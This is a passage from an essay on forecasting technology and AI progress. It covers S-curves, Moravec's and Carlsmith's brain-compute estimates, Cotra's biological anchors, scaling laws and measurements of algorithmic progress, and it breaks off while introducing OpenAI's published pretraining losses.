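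### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

All these forecasts assume that growth continues in the same way. Many things grow along an S-curve instead, rising exponentially at first and then levelling off at a ceiling. The standard S-curve is the logistic function:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

The S-curve is y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where L is the ceiling, k is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the time at which y reaches half the ceiling. Long before t₀, the curve is almost identical to the exponential E = L × e^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing y by E gives 1 / (1 + e^(k(t − t₀))), which equals 1 − f, where f = y/L is the fraction of the ceiling reached so far. The S-curve is therefore below the exponential by exactly the fraction f. For example, when the S-curve has reached 10 percent of its ceiling, it is 10 percent below the exponential.

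The growth rate equals k × (1 − f), so it also falls by the fraction f. The table shows a quantity that initially doubles every two years.

| Share of ceiling reached | Years since 1 percent | Gap below the exponential | Doubling time at the current rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0 | 1 percent | 2.0 years |
| 10 percent | 6.9 | 10 percent | 2.2 years |
| 50 percent | 13.3 | 50 percent | 4 years |
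| 90 percent | 19.6 | 90 percent | 20 years |

After seven years of growth, when the curve reaches 10 percent of its ceiling, it is only 10 percent below the exponential. Transistor prices typically stray from their trend by more than twice that in a single year, so nobody could detect the gap in data of that kind. But less than 13 years later, the exponential is ten times too high.

A forecaster who expects an S-curve still has to guess its ceiling, which is hard to estimate from early data. In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) fitted both kinds of curve to data up to 2015 and projected wind and solar's share of the world's electricity in 2023.

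| | Exponential | Logistic | Actual share in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 13 percent | 5 percent | 7 percent |
| Solar | 12 percent | 1.5 percent | 5.3 percent |

The exponential curve gave about twice the true share for both wind and solar, and the logistic curve gave less than a third of the true share for solar. Jakhmola and colleagues came much closer, with 7.8 percent for wind and 4.8 percent for solar, by looking beyond global totals to growth in countries that adopted the technologies early. Growth in those countries often slowed and then picked up again after a change in policy.

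A good exponential fit and an apparent slowdown are both weak evidence about how close a trend is to its ceiling. Kurzweil argues that as one technology's S-curve flattens, a new technology starts another. Records of AI capabilities, most of which cover only a few years, leave the same uncertainty about how close a ceiling is.

### Brooks and the iPod

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the PackBot, argued in a 2017 MIT Technology Review essay that many people forget about limits to growth. He called this "exponentialism", the habit of assuming that any exponential used in an argument will continue. He had used one himself in the early 2000s, while raising money for MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, when he listed the growing storage of iPod music players costing $400 or less to show sponsors how fast things were changing.

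| Year | Gigabytes |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 10 |
| 2003 | 20 |
| 2004 | 40 |
| 2006 | 80 |
| 2007 | 160 |

Brooks wrote that if the trend had continued to 2017, a $400 iPod would have had 160,000 gigabytes of storage. The best iPhone that year had 256 gigabytes and cost far more than $400. His figure assumes that storage doubled every year, but the table has four doublings in five years, or one every 15 months. At that rate, the forecast for 2017 is about 41,000 gigabytes, still 160 times what the iPhone had.

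Brooks says exponentials stop when they reach a physical limit or when nobody has an economic reason to continue them. The iPod's storage stopped growing for lack of demand, since 160 gigabytes already held any reasonable person's music, photos and videos. Moore's 1965 forecast was based on an equally short record and looked equally far ahead, but it was close to correct. Computer makers, unlike iPod owners, kept finding uses for more components. A forecaster could not have told from the two sets of numbers which trend would last.

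He applied the same reasoning to AI, calling the success of deep learning an isolated event that gave no grounds for expecting steady gains. That judgment now looks mistaken because AI systems have improved rapidly ever since, though he was right that no law guaranteed this improvement.

### Trend models and expert judgment

Forecasts by people who understand a technology can also fail badly, as they did for solar power. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams had made them using large models of energy and the economy. The average projection was 2.6 percent a year and all were below 6 percent, but costs actually fell by 15 percent a year. Over the decade, costs fell by about 80 percent, compared with about 23 percent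 under the average projection. A forecast that other researchers made in 2010 using Wright's law was far more accurate.

Many of the models already contained Wright's law, but the modellers had also assumed minimum costs for solar power and limits on how fast people could install it. Way and colleagues found that actual costs had repeatedly fallen below those minimums. The projections described what might happen under various policies, so they were not strictly forecasts. But the ones Way and colleagues plotted against actual costs assumed strong climate policies and rapid innovation, and they were still too pessimistic.

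*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021) makes a more direct comparison, between experts' cost estimates for six energy technologies, collected in structured surveys, and forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws. The actual costs in 2019 fell within the trend models' ranges much more often than within the experts'. The models' central estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. Nearly all the forecasts, including the models', underestimated progress. The test covers at most ten years and a single sector in which governments were promoting new technology, so it is much narrower than the test on 53 technologies.

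Battery prices have fallen faster than experts forecast. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, whose overall trend had battery packs reaching about $100 per kilowatt-hour around 2050. The market price reached that level in 2024. pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025) reports that a review of 40 studies and 150 scenarios found projections for solar power and batteries still too pessimistic.

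Experts are sometimes too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. The more general fault is overconfidence. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that actual values too often fall outside the ranges that experts give. Social pressure may also push experts toward caution. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk being laughed at if they forecast an 80 percent fall in cost within ten years, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that fast.

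This evidence supports using trend models rather than unaided judgment to forecast the cost of a product with a long record. It gives much weaker support for extending other kinds of trend. Alongside their cost forecasts, Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the growth of solar energy use and found that it would reach 20 percent of the world's energy consumption by 2027. They warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend, and production has since done so. Jakhmola and colleagues' central projection is that solar power will supply 12.3 percent of electricity in 2030, and electricity is only part of energy consumption.

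### When extrapolation is reasonable

The record of a trend should be at least as long as the forecast based on it. Epoch AI's three-year record of calculations per dollar is consistent with a doubling time anywhere from 1.4 to 2.3 years. Over a decade, that range implies an improvement of between 20-fold and 140-fold, before allowing for future shocks.

The measure must also keep the same meaning, and it should not hide a part that is not improving. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that wind turbines have become about 4 percent cheaper each year since 1980, while the cost of installing them and connecting them to the grid has not fallen. They expect the price of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, because these other costs make up more of the total as turbines get cheaper. The price of a robot would level off in the same way if its processor kept getting cheaper and its motors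 did not.

A trend can continue only if whatever drives it can keep growing. If the power needs of the largest AI supercomputer kept doubling every year, a single machine would need about 300 gigawatts by 2035, roughly 60 times what New York City uses. Long before that, builders would have to find another way to increase performance or accept slower growth.

Finally, the trend should not reach a known limit within the forecast period. Solar power's cost has fallen below its supposed floors, which is a reason to distrust limits based only on what seems plausible. Other limits follow from arithmetic. At their present growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, according to Baumgärtner and Farmer, so growth in installations has to slow before then, however cheap the panels become.

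## Estimates of the computing power that human-level machines need

Forecasters can use a price trend to estimate when a given amount of computing will become affordable, but they need a separate estimate of how much a human-level machine requires. Since the 1970s, several have based that estimate on the human brain. They estimate how much calculation the brain does, extend the trend to the date when a cheap computer can do as much, and expect machines with human abilities at about that time.

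### Moravec's estimate from the retina

The best-known estimate comes from *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec began with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood it fairly well, and roboticists had already written programs that did similar work. He measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

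1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports edges or movement in its own patch of the image. They do so about ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of it does as much work for its size, matching the whole brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

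The third step is the riskiest because the retina may not be typical of the brain. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) called it "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a computer of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why he and Deep Blue were evenly matched. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. An estimate for the brain ten times lower would have required an efficiency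 of one third, and an estimate ten times higher would have required one three-hundredth. Neither efficiency is obviously wrong, so the check rules out very few estimates.

Moravec also estimated the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, allowing one byte for each of its about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Computers had long had roughly one megabyte of memory per MIPS, so this was consistent with his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain's computing power.

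### How much an error moves the date

Moravec did not expect anyone to spend tens of millions of dollars on a machine that did what any person can do. He therefore expected human-like machines when enough computing power would cost about $1,000, which he predicted for the 2020s. He estimated that the personal computers of 1999 were a million times too weak, a gap of 20 doublings.

If human-level machines need E times the estimated computing power, the projected date for reaching that power is later by T × log₂E, where T is the doubling time. A tenfold underestimate delays the date by about 3.3 doubling times.

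| Doubling time | Gap closes in | Delay if the brain needs 10 times more | Delay if it needs 1,000 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2019 | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 18 months | 2029 | 5 years | 15 years |
| 2 years | 2039 | 6.6 years | 20 years |

This is why a crude guess about the brain can still give a usable date for the hardware. The date depends more on the assumed doubling time. Moravec believed that computing power doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the late 1990s. Assuming two years instead of one moves the date by 20 years. Errors in the brain estimate also matter more when progress is slower. The price-performance of ordinary processors has lately doubled only about every eight years, and at that rate a tenfold error moves the date by 27 years.

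### Other estimates

Moravec's estimate rose a hundredfold over 25 years, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In 1974 he estimated 10^12 operations a second by comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits. For his 1988 book *Mind Children* he used the retina and scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave 10^13. He reached 10^14 by scaling up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. His predicted date hardly changed. In the 1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to reach his target by about 2020 or 2030, and in the 1990s he expected a $1,000 computer to reach the higher target by about 2030, because prices had fallen faster than before.

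*Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a published exchange between Moravec and his readers, discusses whether to base the estimate on neurons or volume. Anders Sandberg argued for counting neurons and thought that this would raise the estimate. By his own figures, counting neurons would lower it, because the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Moravec replied that volume is the better guide because evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one twice the size. Sandberg also counted signals between groups of neurons and got 10^16 operations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

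In 2001, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 operations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023, according to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021). His estimate was 200 times Moravec's, but his date was no later because he expected computing power to grow faster. He forecast that $1,000 computers would improve another ten-billion-fold by 2049, which means doubling about every nine months.

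Joseph Carlsmith, who worked for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, wrote the fullest review, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to a count of the signals between neurons. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, and he assumed that each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. He allowed 1 to 100 operations for each signal, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. He thought that learning and other kinds of signalling would probably fit within the same range.

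He had less trust in estimates based on the retina. In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), he pointed out that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. For example, it can anticipate movement and signal that something expected is missing. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately need 10^13 to 10^14 operations a second for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up to the whole brain adds uncertainty of a factor of 1,000, depending on whether one scales by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. The resulting estimates for the whole brain are 10^12 to 10^15 operations a second from Moravec's figure and 10^16 to 10^20 from the neural networks.

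Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough for a human-level machine, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 are needed at under 10 percent, partly because physics sets a minimum on the energy a computation uses and the brain uses little energy. He compared the problem to asking how many bricks it takes to bridge a river when the only existing bridge is made of steel. An engineer might work out that 100,000 bricks would certainly be enough, without learning how few a better design would need.

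His range from 10^13 to 10^17 spans only about 13 doublings, which would take 13 to 27 years at doubling times of one to two years. That is precise enough for a planner to judge whether the hardware will exist this century, but not whether it will exist this decade.

### What a $2,000 computer can do

Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card released in 2025 at a list price of $1,999, performs about 10^14 operations a second on 32-bit numbers and more than ten times as many on the 4-bit numbers that some neural networks use.

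| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | What a card with 10^14 supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10^12 | 100 times the requirement |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | 10 times the requirement |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | all of it |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10^15 | a tenth |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | a two-hundredth |
| Carlsmith, very probably enough | 10^21 | a ten-millionth |

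Moravec's hardware forecast was therefore about right for arithmetic on graphics chips, but it failed for the general-purpose computers he had in mind. A desktop processor with 16 cores, each executing about three instructions per cycle at five billion cycles a second, reaches about 240,000 MIPS, which is about 400 times too few. Memory has fallen even further behind. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times less than Moravec's estimate for the brain. Carlsmith had warned that a machine could perform enough operations per second but have too little memory, or move data too slowly, to make use of them.

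And even a card with enough of everything would need a program that thinks.

### Hanson's question about supercomputers

Moravec knew that powerful computers also need software, but he thought that programmers would develop it once they had enough computing power. His evidence came from the history of AI. Early researchers used some of the largest computers of their day, which ran at about 1 MIPS. As budgets shrank, they moved to cheaper machines, and in 1990 a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, although computers in general had become 100,000 times as powerful since 1960. Then the power available to AI programs began to double every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. During those years, robots began to drive across country and programs began to recognize speech.

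The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that if progress depends on the power of each researcher's computer, a funding agency should dismiss most researchers and give supercomputers to the rest. He asked whether Moravec would endorse this odd implication.

Moravec answered that moving all the field's equipment to 1 percent of its laboratories would make each of them a hundred times as powerful, but that normal progress would bring the same gain in only about seven years. He added that the political fallout would probably cost the field 90 percent of its funding. Hanson pointed out that the chosen laboratories would still have ten times as much computing power each, so by Moravec's logic the cut would be worthwhile.

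Moravec then sketched a model. In it, a thousand researchers, each starting with a 100-MIPS workstation, would succeed in year 20, when the price of computing had fallen far enough for each to have 100 million MIPS. Ten researchers with supercomputers would have that much power in year 14, but he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Discovery depends partly on luck, he wrote, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that the model still lacked its most important part, a formula for how the rate of discovery depends on the number of researchers and the power of their machines.

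Moravec conceded a good deal by bringing in the lottery tickets, because if human discoveries are also scarce, hardware alone cannot determine when human-level machines arrive. Hanson questioned the evidence on related grounds, arguing that chess, vision and speech had improved with faster computers, but that many researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed limited by computing power. Those researchers worked instead on problems where programs seemed to lack knowledge, and Moravec had not shown that faster machines would bring progress there. Moravec replied that most human knowledge is unconscious and takes enormous computing power as well as memory to reproduce. This explains why computing power might be necessary, but not where the knowledge would come from.

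Another reader, David Villa, asked why no one should immediately spend $20 million on a human-level machine, since it could help design cheaper and better ones. Moravec thought a serious attempt would cost hundreds of millions and too few people believed in it, so he preferred to wait for prices to fall. Companies later did what Villa had suggested and spent billions of dollars on single machines. A date based on $1,000 computers is therefore an estimate of when human-level machines will be cheap to copy, and the first one can arrive earlier on far more expensive hardware.

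### Cotra's biological anchors

That hardware also has to create the program. In machine learning, developers produce a program by training it, which means running it on many examples and adjusting it after each batch. Training takes far more compute than running the finished program once. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 operations to classify one picture and took about 10^19 to train. Moravec had predicted something similar, in which large computers at the factory would train programs that robots would then copy.

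Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, built a forecast around training compute. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when developers could afford to train "transformative AI", roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A summary in *Draft report on AI timelines* sets out the comparison that the model makes for each year:

compute required = compute needed with 2020 algorithms × reduction from better algorithms

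compute available = operations per dollar × dollars that a developer will spend

Cotra estimated the computing power needed with 2020 algorithms as a probability distribution, using six biological comparisons, or anchors. For each year, her model therefore gives the probability that developers can afford enough computing power.

| Anchor | What it assumes training will take |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | as much computation as a brain does while growing up |
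| Three neural network anchors | enough examples to train a network about as powerful as the brain, with feedback on its actions after seconds, after a medium interval or after as long as years |
| Genome | a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, trained by a process resembling evolution |
| Evolution | as much computation as all animal brains did in the course of evolution |

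The anchors are very far apart. At 10^15 operations a second, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first 30 years, only about ten times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Cotra's central figure for evolution was about 10^41 operations. She gave the three neural network anchors 65 percent of the weight and the other anchors 25 percent, and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were too low. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), this produced a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

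### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, thought that Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra had all made the same mistake. In his view, the date of human-level AI depends on how much compute people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much compute a given level of knowledge requires. Forecasters can graph only the first of these, and Yudkowsky argued that ignorance of either of the others is enough to ruin the prediction.

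Yudkowsky illustrated this with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because chips and neurons clearly use energy in different ways. He argued that they also use computation in different ways, and that comparing their computation seems more sensible only because people know less about it. He was confident that a good enough designer could build a mind with less computation than a brain uses. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do many things in parallel that a fast chip could do more efficiently one after another.

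His argument is strong against treating the brain's computing power as the amount that AI needs, but weaker against the idea that this amount is enough. Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra on that ground in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), where he read her report as setting a loose upper limit. On this reading, once developers can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, somebody will do it that way or find a cheaper way, so a new method can only bring the date forward. Cotra had made the same point in the report, but she also saw reasons for delay and in the end offered her dates as a rough central estimate.

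The limit holds only if the brute-force method works, and Yudkowsky doubted that it did. He suspected that the design behind GPT-3, scaled up and trained by the methods of the time, would stop improving a little beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought that a fairly similar design would probably succeed, given enough compute and decades of further invention. Events since then favor Karnofsky, because developers have made language models far more capable with larger networks of the same general kind, although they have also added new training methods.

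Yudkowsky more directly attacked one of the report's numbers, Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. He calculated that, if this rate had held in the past, researchers using the methods of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo, the program that beat top professionals at the board game Go a decade later, with only 8 to 16 times as much computing power. He found this absurd because the techniques behind AlphaGo barely existed in 2006.

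### How the report's inputs fared

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compared Cotra's assumptions with later measurements, using John Crox's review of a related model. Her estimates of the growth in spending and the price of computing were close. She had expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but their efficiency roughly tripled each year. Developers' effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

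A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that transformative AI needs a trillion times the effective compute of 2020.

| Growth in effective compute | Yearly factor | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumptions | 3.6 | about 2042 |
| The same, with measured algorithmic progress | 8.3 | about 2033 |
| All measured values | 10.7 | about 2032 |

Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress moves the date by nine years. Multiplying the computing requirement by ten moves it by less than two years at Cotra's rate and by about one year at the measured rate. Cotra's full model gave later dates than this calculation because growth in that model eventually slows. When Crox put the measured values into the related model, it gave a date of about 2030.

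Cotra based her figure for algorithms mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to reach a fixed score halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to two or three years because researchers can improve a narrow benchmark more easily than a broad ability. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Alexander says the error arose because the study measured progress on an easy task, where researchers had already made most of the gains, while methods improve much faster at the frontier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects estimates for language models, which imply that the compute needed halves every six to eight months.

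So the comparison with the brain, which gave the method its name, turned out to matter least to the forecast. Alexander found that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network working on tasks of hours to days, hardly changes the result. Yudkowsky's objection was partly right, because the forecast used the wrong figure for the growth of knowledge. But researchers have measured that growth, at least for language models, which counts against his claim that nobody could graph it. As of early 2026, Alexander saw no change in AI methods large enough to make the measure stop working.

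So far, the test shows that Cotra misjudged how fast developers would approach the amount of compute she thought was required, but not whether she estimated that amount correctly. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn criticized the report for giving the required compute a wide distribution while entering the rate of algorithmic progress and the price trend as single values. Her model therefore gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely.

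## How much computing power contributes to better software

Anyone who predicts that better chips will lead to better software has to explain where that software will come from. For most of the history of computing, critics could point out that programs had improved far less than the machines they ran on.

### Hardware is not software

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, objected in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) that processors were improving exponentially but software was not. One small mistake or unexpected input can stop a large program from working altogether, and large programs become harder to manage as programmers add to them. Faster chips let people run bigger programs, but these break in the same ways.

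Niklaus Wirth, the Swiss designer of the programming language Pascal, thought software was wasting the gains from hardware. In *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995), he credited his colleague Martin Reiser with the remark that software gets slower faster than hardware gets faster. A text editor had needed about 8,000 bytes of memory 25 years earlier, and the editors of 1995 needed a hundred times as much. Wirth blamed unnecessary features and hurried work.

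In *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020), Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues measured how much speed inefficient software can waste. They multiplied two tables of numbers, each with 4,096 rows and columns, on one modern computer. A simple Python program took about seven hours. A version tailored to the chip took less than half a second, making it about 60,000 times faster. Chips that doubled in speed every two years would take 32 years to provide the same gain.

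Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, applied the objection to AI in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006). He argued that exponential growth in hardware does not prove that anyone will find the right programs. He did not rule out human-level machines, since he believed that the mind is a kind of computation.

Lanier and Wirth were describing programs that people write line by line, and the objection still holds for those programs. It is weaker for programs that a computer produces by training, because extra computing power helps to make them as well as run them.

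### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had been the most effective by a large margin. Researchers kept building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first but later held them back, and simpler methods running on faster machines overtook their programs.

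In chess, the program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, in programs that learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton thought search and learning were the two methods that could keep improving as compute grew, and he gave the falling cost of computation as the underlying reason. A researcher who plans a project around today's computers will choose methods that suit them, but much more powerful computers arrive soon after the project ends.

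Brooks answered a week later in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers still relied on their own ingenuity and had only applied it to different parts of the work. Networks that recognize pictures work well partly because their designers built in the fact that an object looks the same wherever it appears in the image. People also had to collect and label the training pictures. Brooks also doubted that anyone should rely on ever more computation when Moore's law was slowing.

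The success of language models since 2019 supports Sutton's prediction about which methods would succeed. Brooks was right that people still had to invent the methods that use the computing power. Sutton's examples do not show how much the computing power and the methods each contributed, so this has to be measured.

### Measurements in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other fields

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses records from chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration to calculate how closely performance followed computing power in each field. Computing power explained between 49 and 94 percent of the improvement.

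In all five fields, steady improvement took exponentially growing computing power. The relationship has roughly this form:

performance = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount, b, to performance. Users therefore see steady progress when hardware grows exponentially, and the part of that progress that comes from hardware stops if hardware stops improving. The computers in Singer's forecast, 5,800 times as powerful, would improve a weather forecaster's performance by about 3.8b, since the base-10 logarithm of 5,800 is about 3.8.

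The study's data cannot fully separate the effect of faster computers from the effect of better programming methods, because computers and methods improved over the same decades. A statistical comparison can easily credit the computers with some of the gains that came from better methods.

Katja Grace tried to separate the effects of better hardware and better methods in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI. She gathered existing comparisons of old and new programs on the same computer, which show the effect of better methods, and existing results from giving one program more computing time, which show the effect of better hardware.

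| Domain | Progress | Contribution of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Games | chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades; Go programs gained about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year over three | about half |
| Factoring large numbers | the record grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades | unclear, though computing power rose 10,000-fold |
| Physics simulation | large gains in many kinds of simulation | about half |
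| Optimization | some programs doubled in speed every year on the same hardware | smaller than that of methods in these cases |
| Logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | uneven gains that depended on the type of puzzle | no clear estimate |
| Machine learning | ever smaller gains in accuracy, with some recent acceleration in vision | no clear estimate |

Grace found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. Hardware would then account for between half and two thirds of the total improvement. She warned that some of the examples were well known because the software had improved so much. This applies to the physics simulations and to the optimization programs, which are the same kind of case as the 43,000-fold gain that Brynjolfsson and McAfee cited.

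In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Sherry and Thompson sought a less selective answer by tracing the history of 113 families of algorithms through textbooks and more than 1,000 research papers. Each family solves one kind of problem. On large problems, 43 percent of the families had improved at least as fast as hardware. But about half of all the families had improved little or not at all since their invention, so their users got almost all their speed gains from better hardware.

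### Scaling laws

Developers of language models can measure the effect of compute more directly, because they can train the same kind of network at many sizes. They score each network by its loss on text that was not in the training data. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, but text is never completely predictable, so the lowest possible loss on any real dataset is above zero.

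The physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls smoothly as a power of compute, with some trends holding over a more than ten-million-fold range. With a floor included, the formula is

L(C) = E + a × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, E is the floor, and a and b are fitted constants. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Their results imply that E is 1.69 and b is about 0.154 if developers divide compute optimally between a larger network and more text.

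Their own large model, Chinchilla, shows what ten times as much compute buys.

1. Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 operations to train. The formula gives it a loss of 1.94, which is 0.25 above the floor.
2. Ten times the compute multiplies the part above the floor by 10^(−0.154), or 0.70, and reduces it to 0.17.
3. The total loss falls to 1.86, an improvement of 4 percent.
4. Perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, falls from 6.9 to 6.4. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 6.4 equally likely tokens instead of 6.9.

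Another tenfold increase would lower the loss by only 0.05. If a developer's budget stayed the same and chips kept doubling their calculations per dollar every 1.7 years, as they have recently, each tenfold increase would take 5.6 years.

Scaling laws have produced accurate predictions. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss before training finished, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But a forecast of loss doesn't show what a model will be able to do. A 4 percent fall in loss might mean slightly better prose, or it might let a model solve problems it had always failed.

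### How quickly methods improve

Algorithmic progress has the same effect on loss as extra compute, so researchers usually express it as compute saved. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. It still attributed 60 to 95 percent of the performance gains to larger amounts of compute, because spending on training had grown so quickly.

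*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) gives a later, higher estimate. It compares models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests of ability into one scale. The compute needed to reach a given score fell about sixfold a year, or by half every four to five months. Part of the difference may come from the measure, since test scores also reflect training done after a model has learned to predict text.

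Researchers disagree about where these gains came from. The 2024 estimate implies that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed one improvement at a time from small modern models and measured how much more compute each model then needed. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain. Others they found in the literature contributed less than another tenfold, so the total was under 100-fold.

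Most of the missing gain depended on scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, has a steeper scaling law than the older LSTM, so its advantage grows with compute. Counting this, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of about 6,900-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers. A method whose advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute would save almost nothing in a small experiment, but it would make a model trained with a million times as much compute 64 times more efficient. If most algorithmic progress is like this, it is not separate from compute, because nobody would have received the benefit without large computers.

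In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss of 3.28 in the shortest time on eight H100 chips. In *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, or about 6.5-fold a year on the same chips.

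This looks faster than the slow progress Gundlach and colleagues found in small models, but the competition measures minutes rather than operations. Contestants can win by keeping the chips busier, as Leiserson and colleagues did with their matrices, or by finding methods that need less calculation. Large developers may already have made many of the same savings. METR also cautions that methods for a model this small may not carry over to the largest ones, and that the records leave out failed ideas. The 31-fold figure therefore excludes the compute contestants used on failed experiments.

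### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Until late 2026, outsiders had to estimate most of this from published models, because leading developers kept their losses secret. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text, before developers teach it to follow instructions or reason at length. OpenAI measured the losses on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

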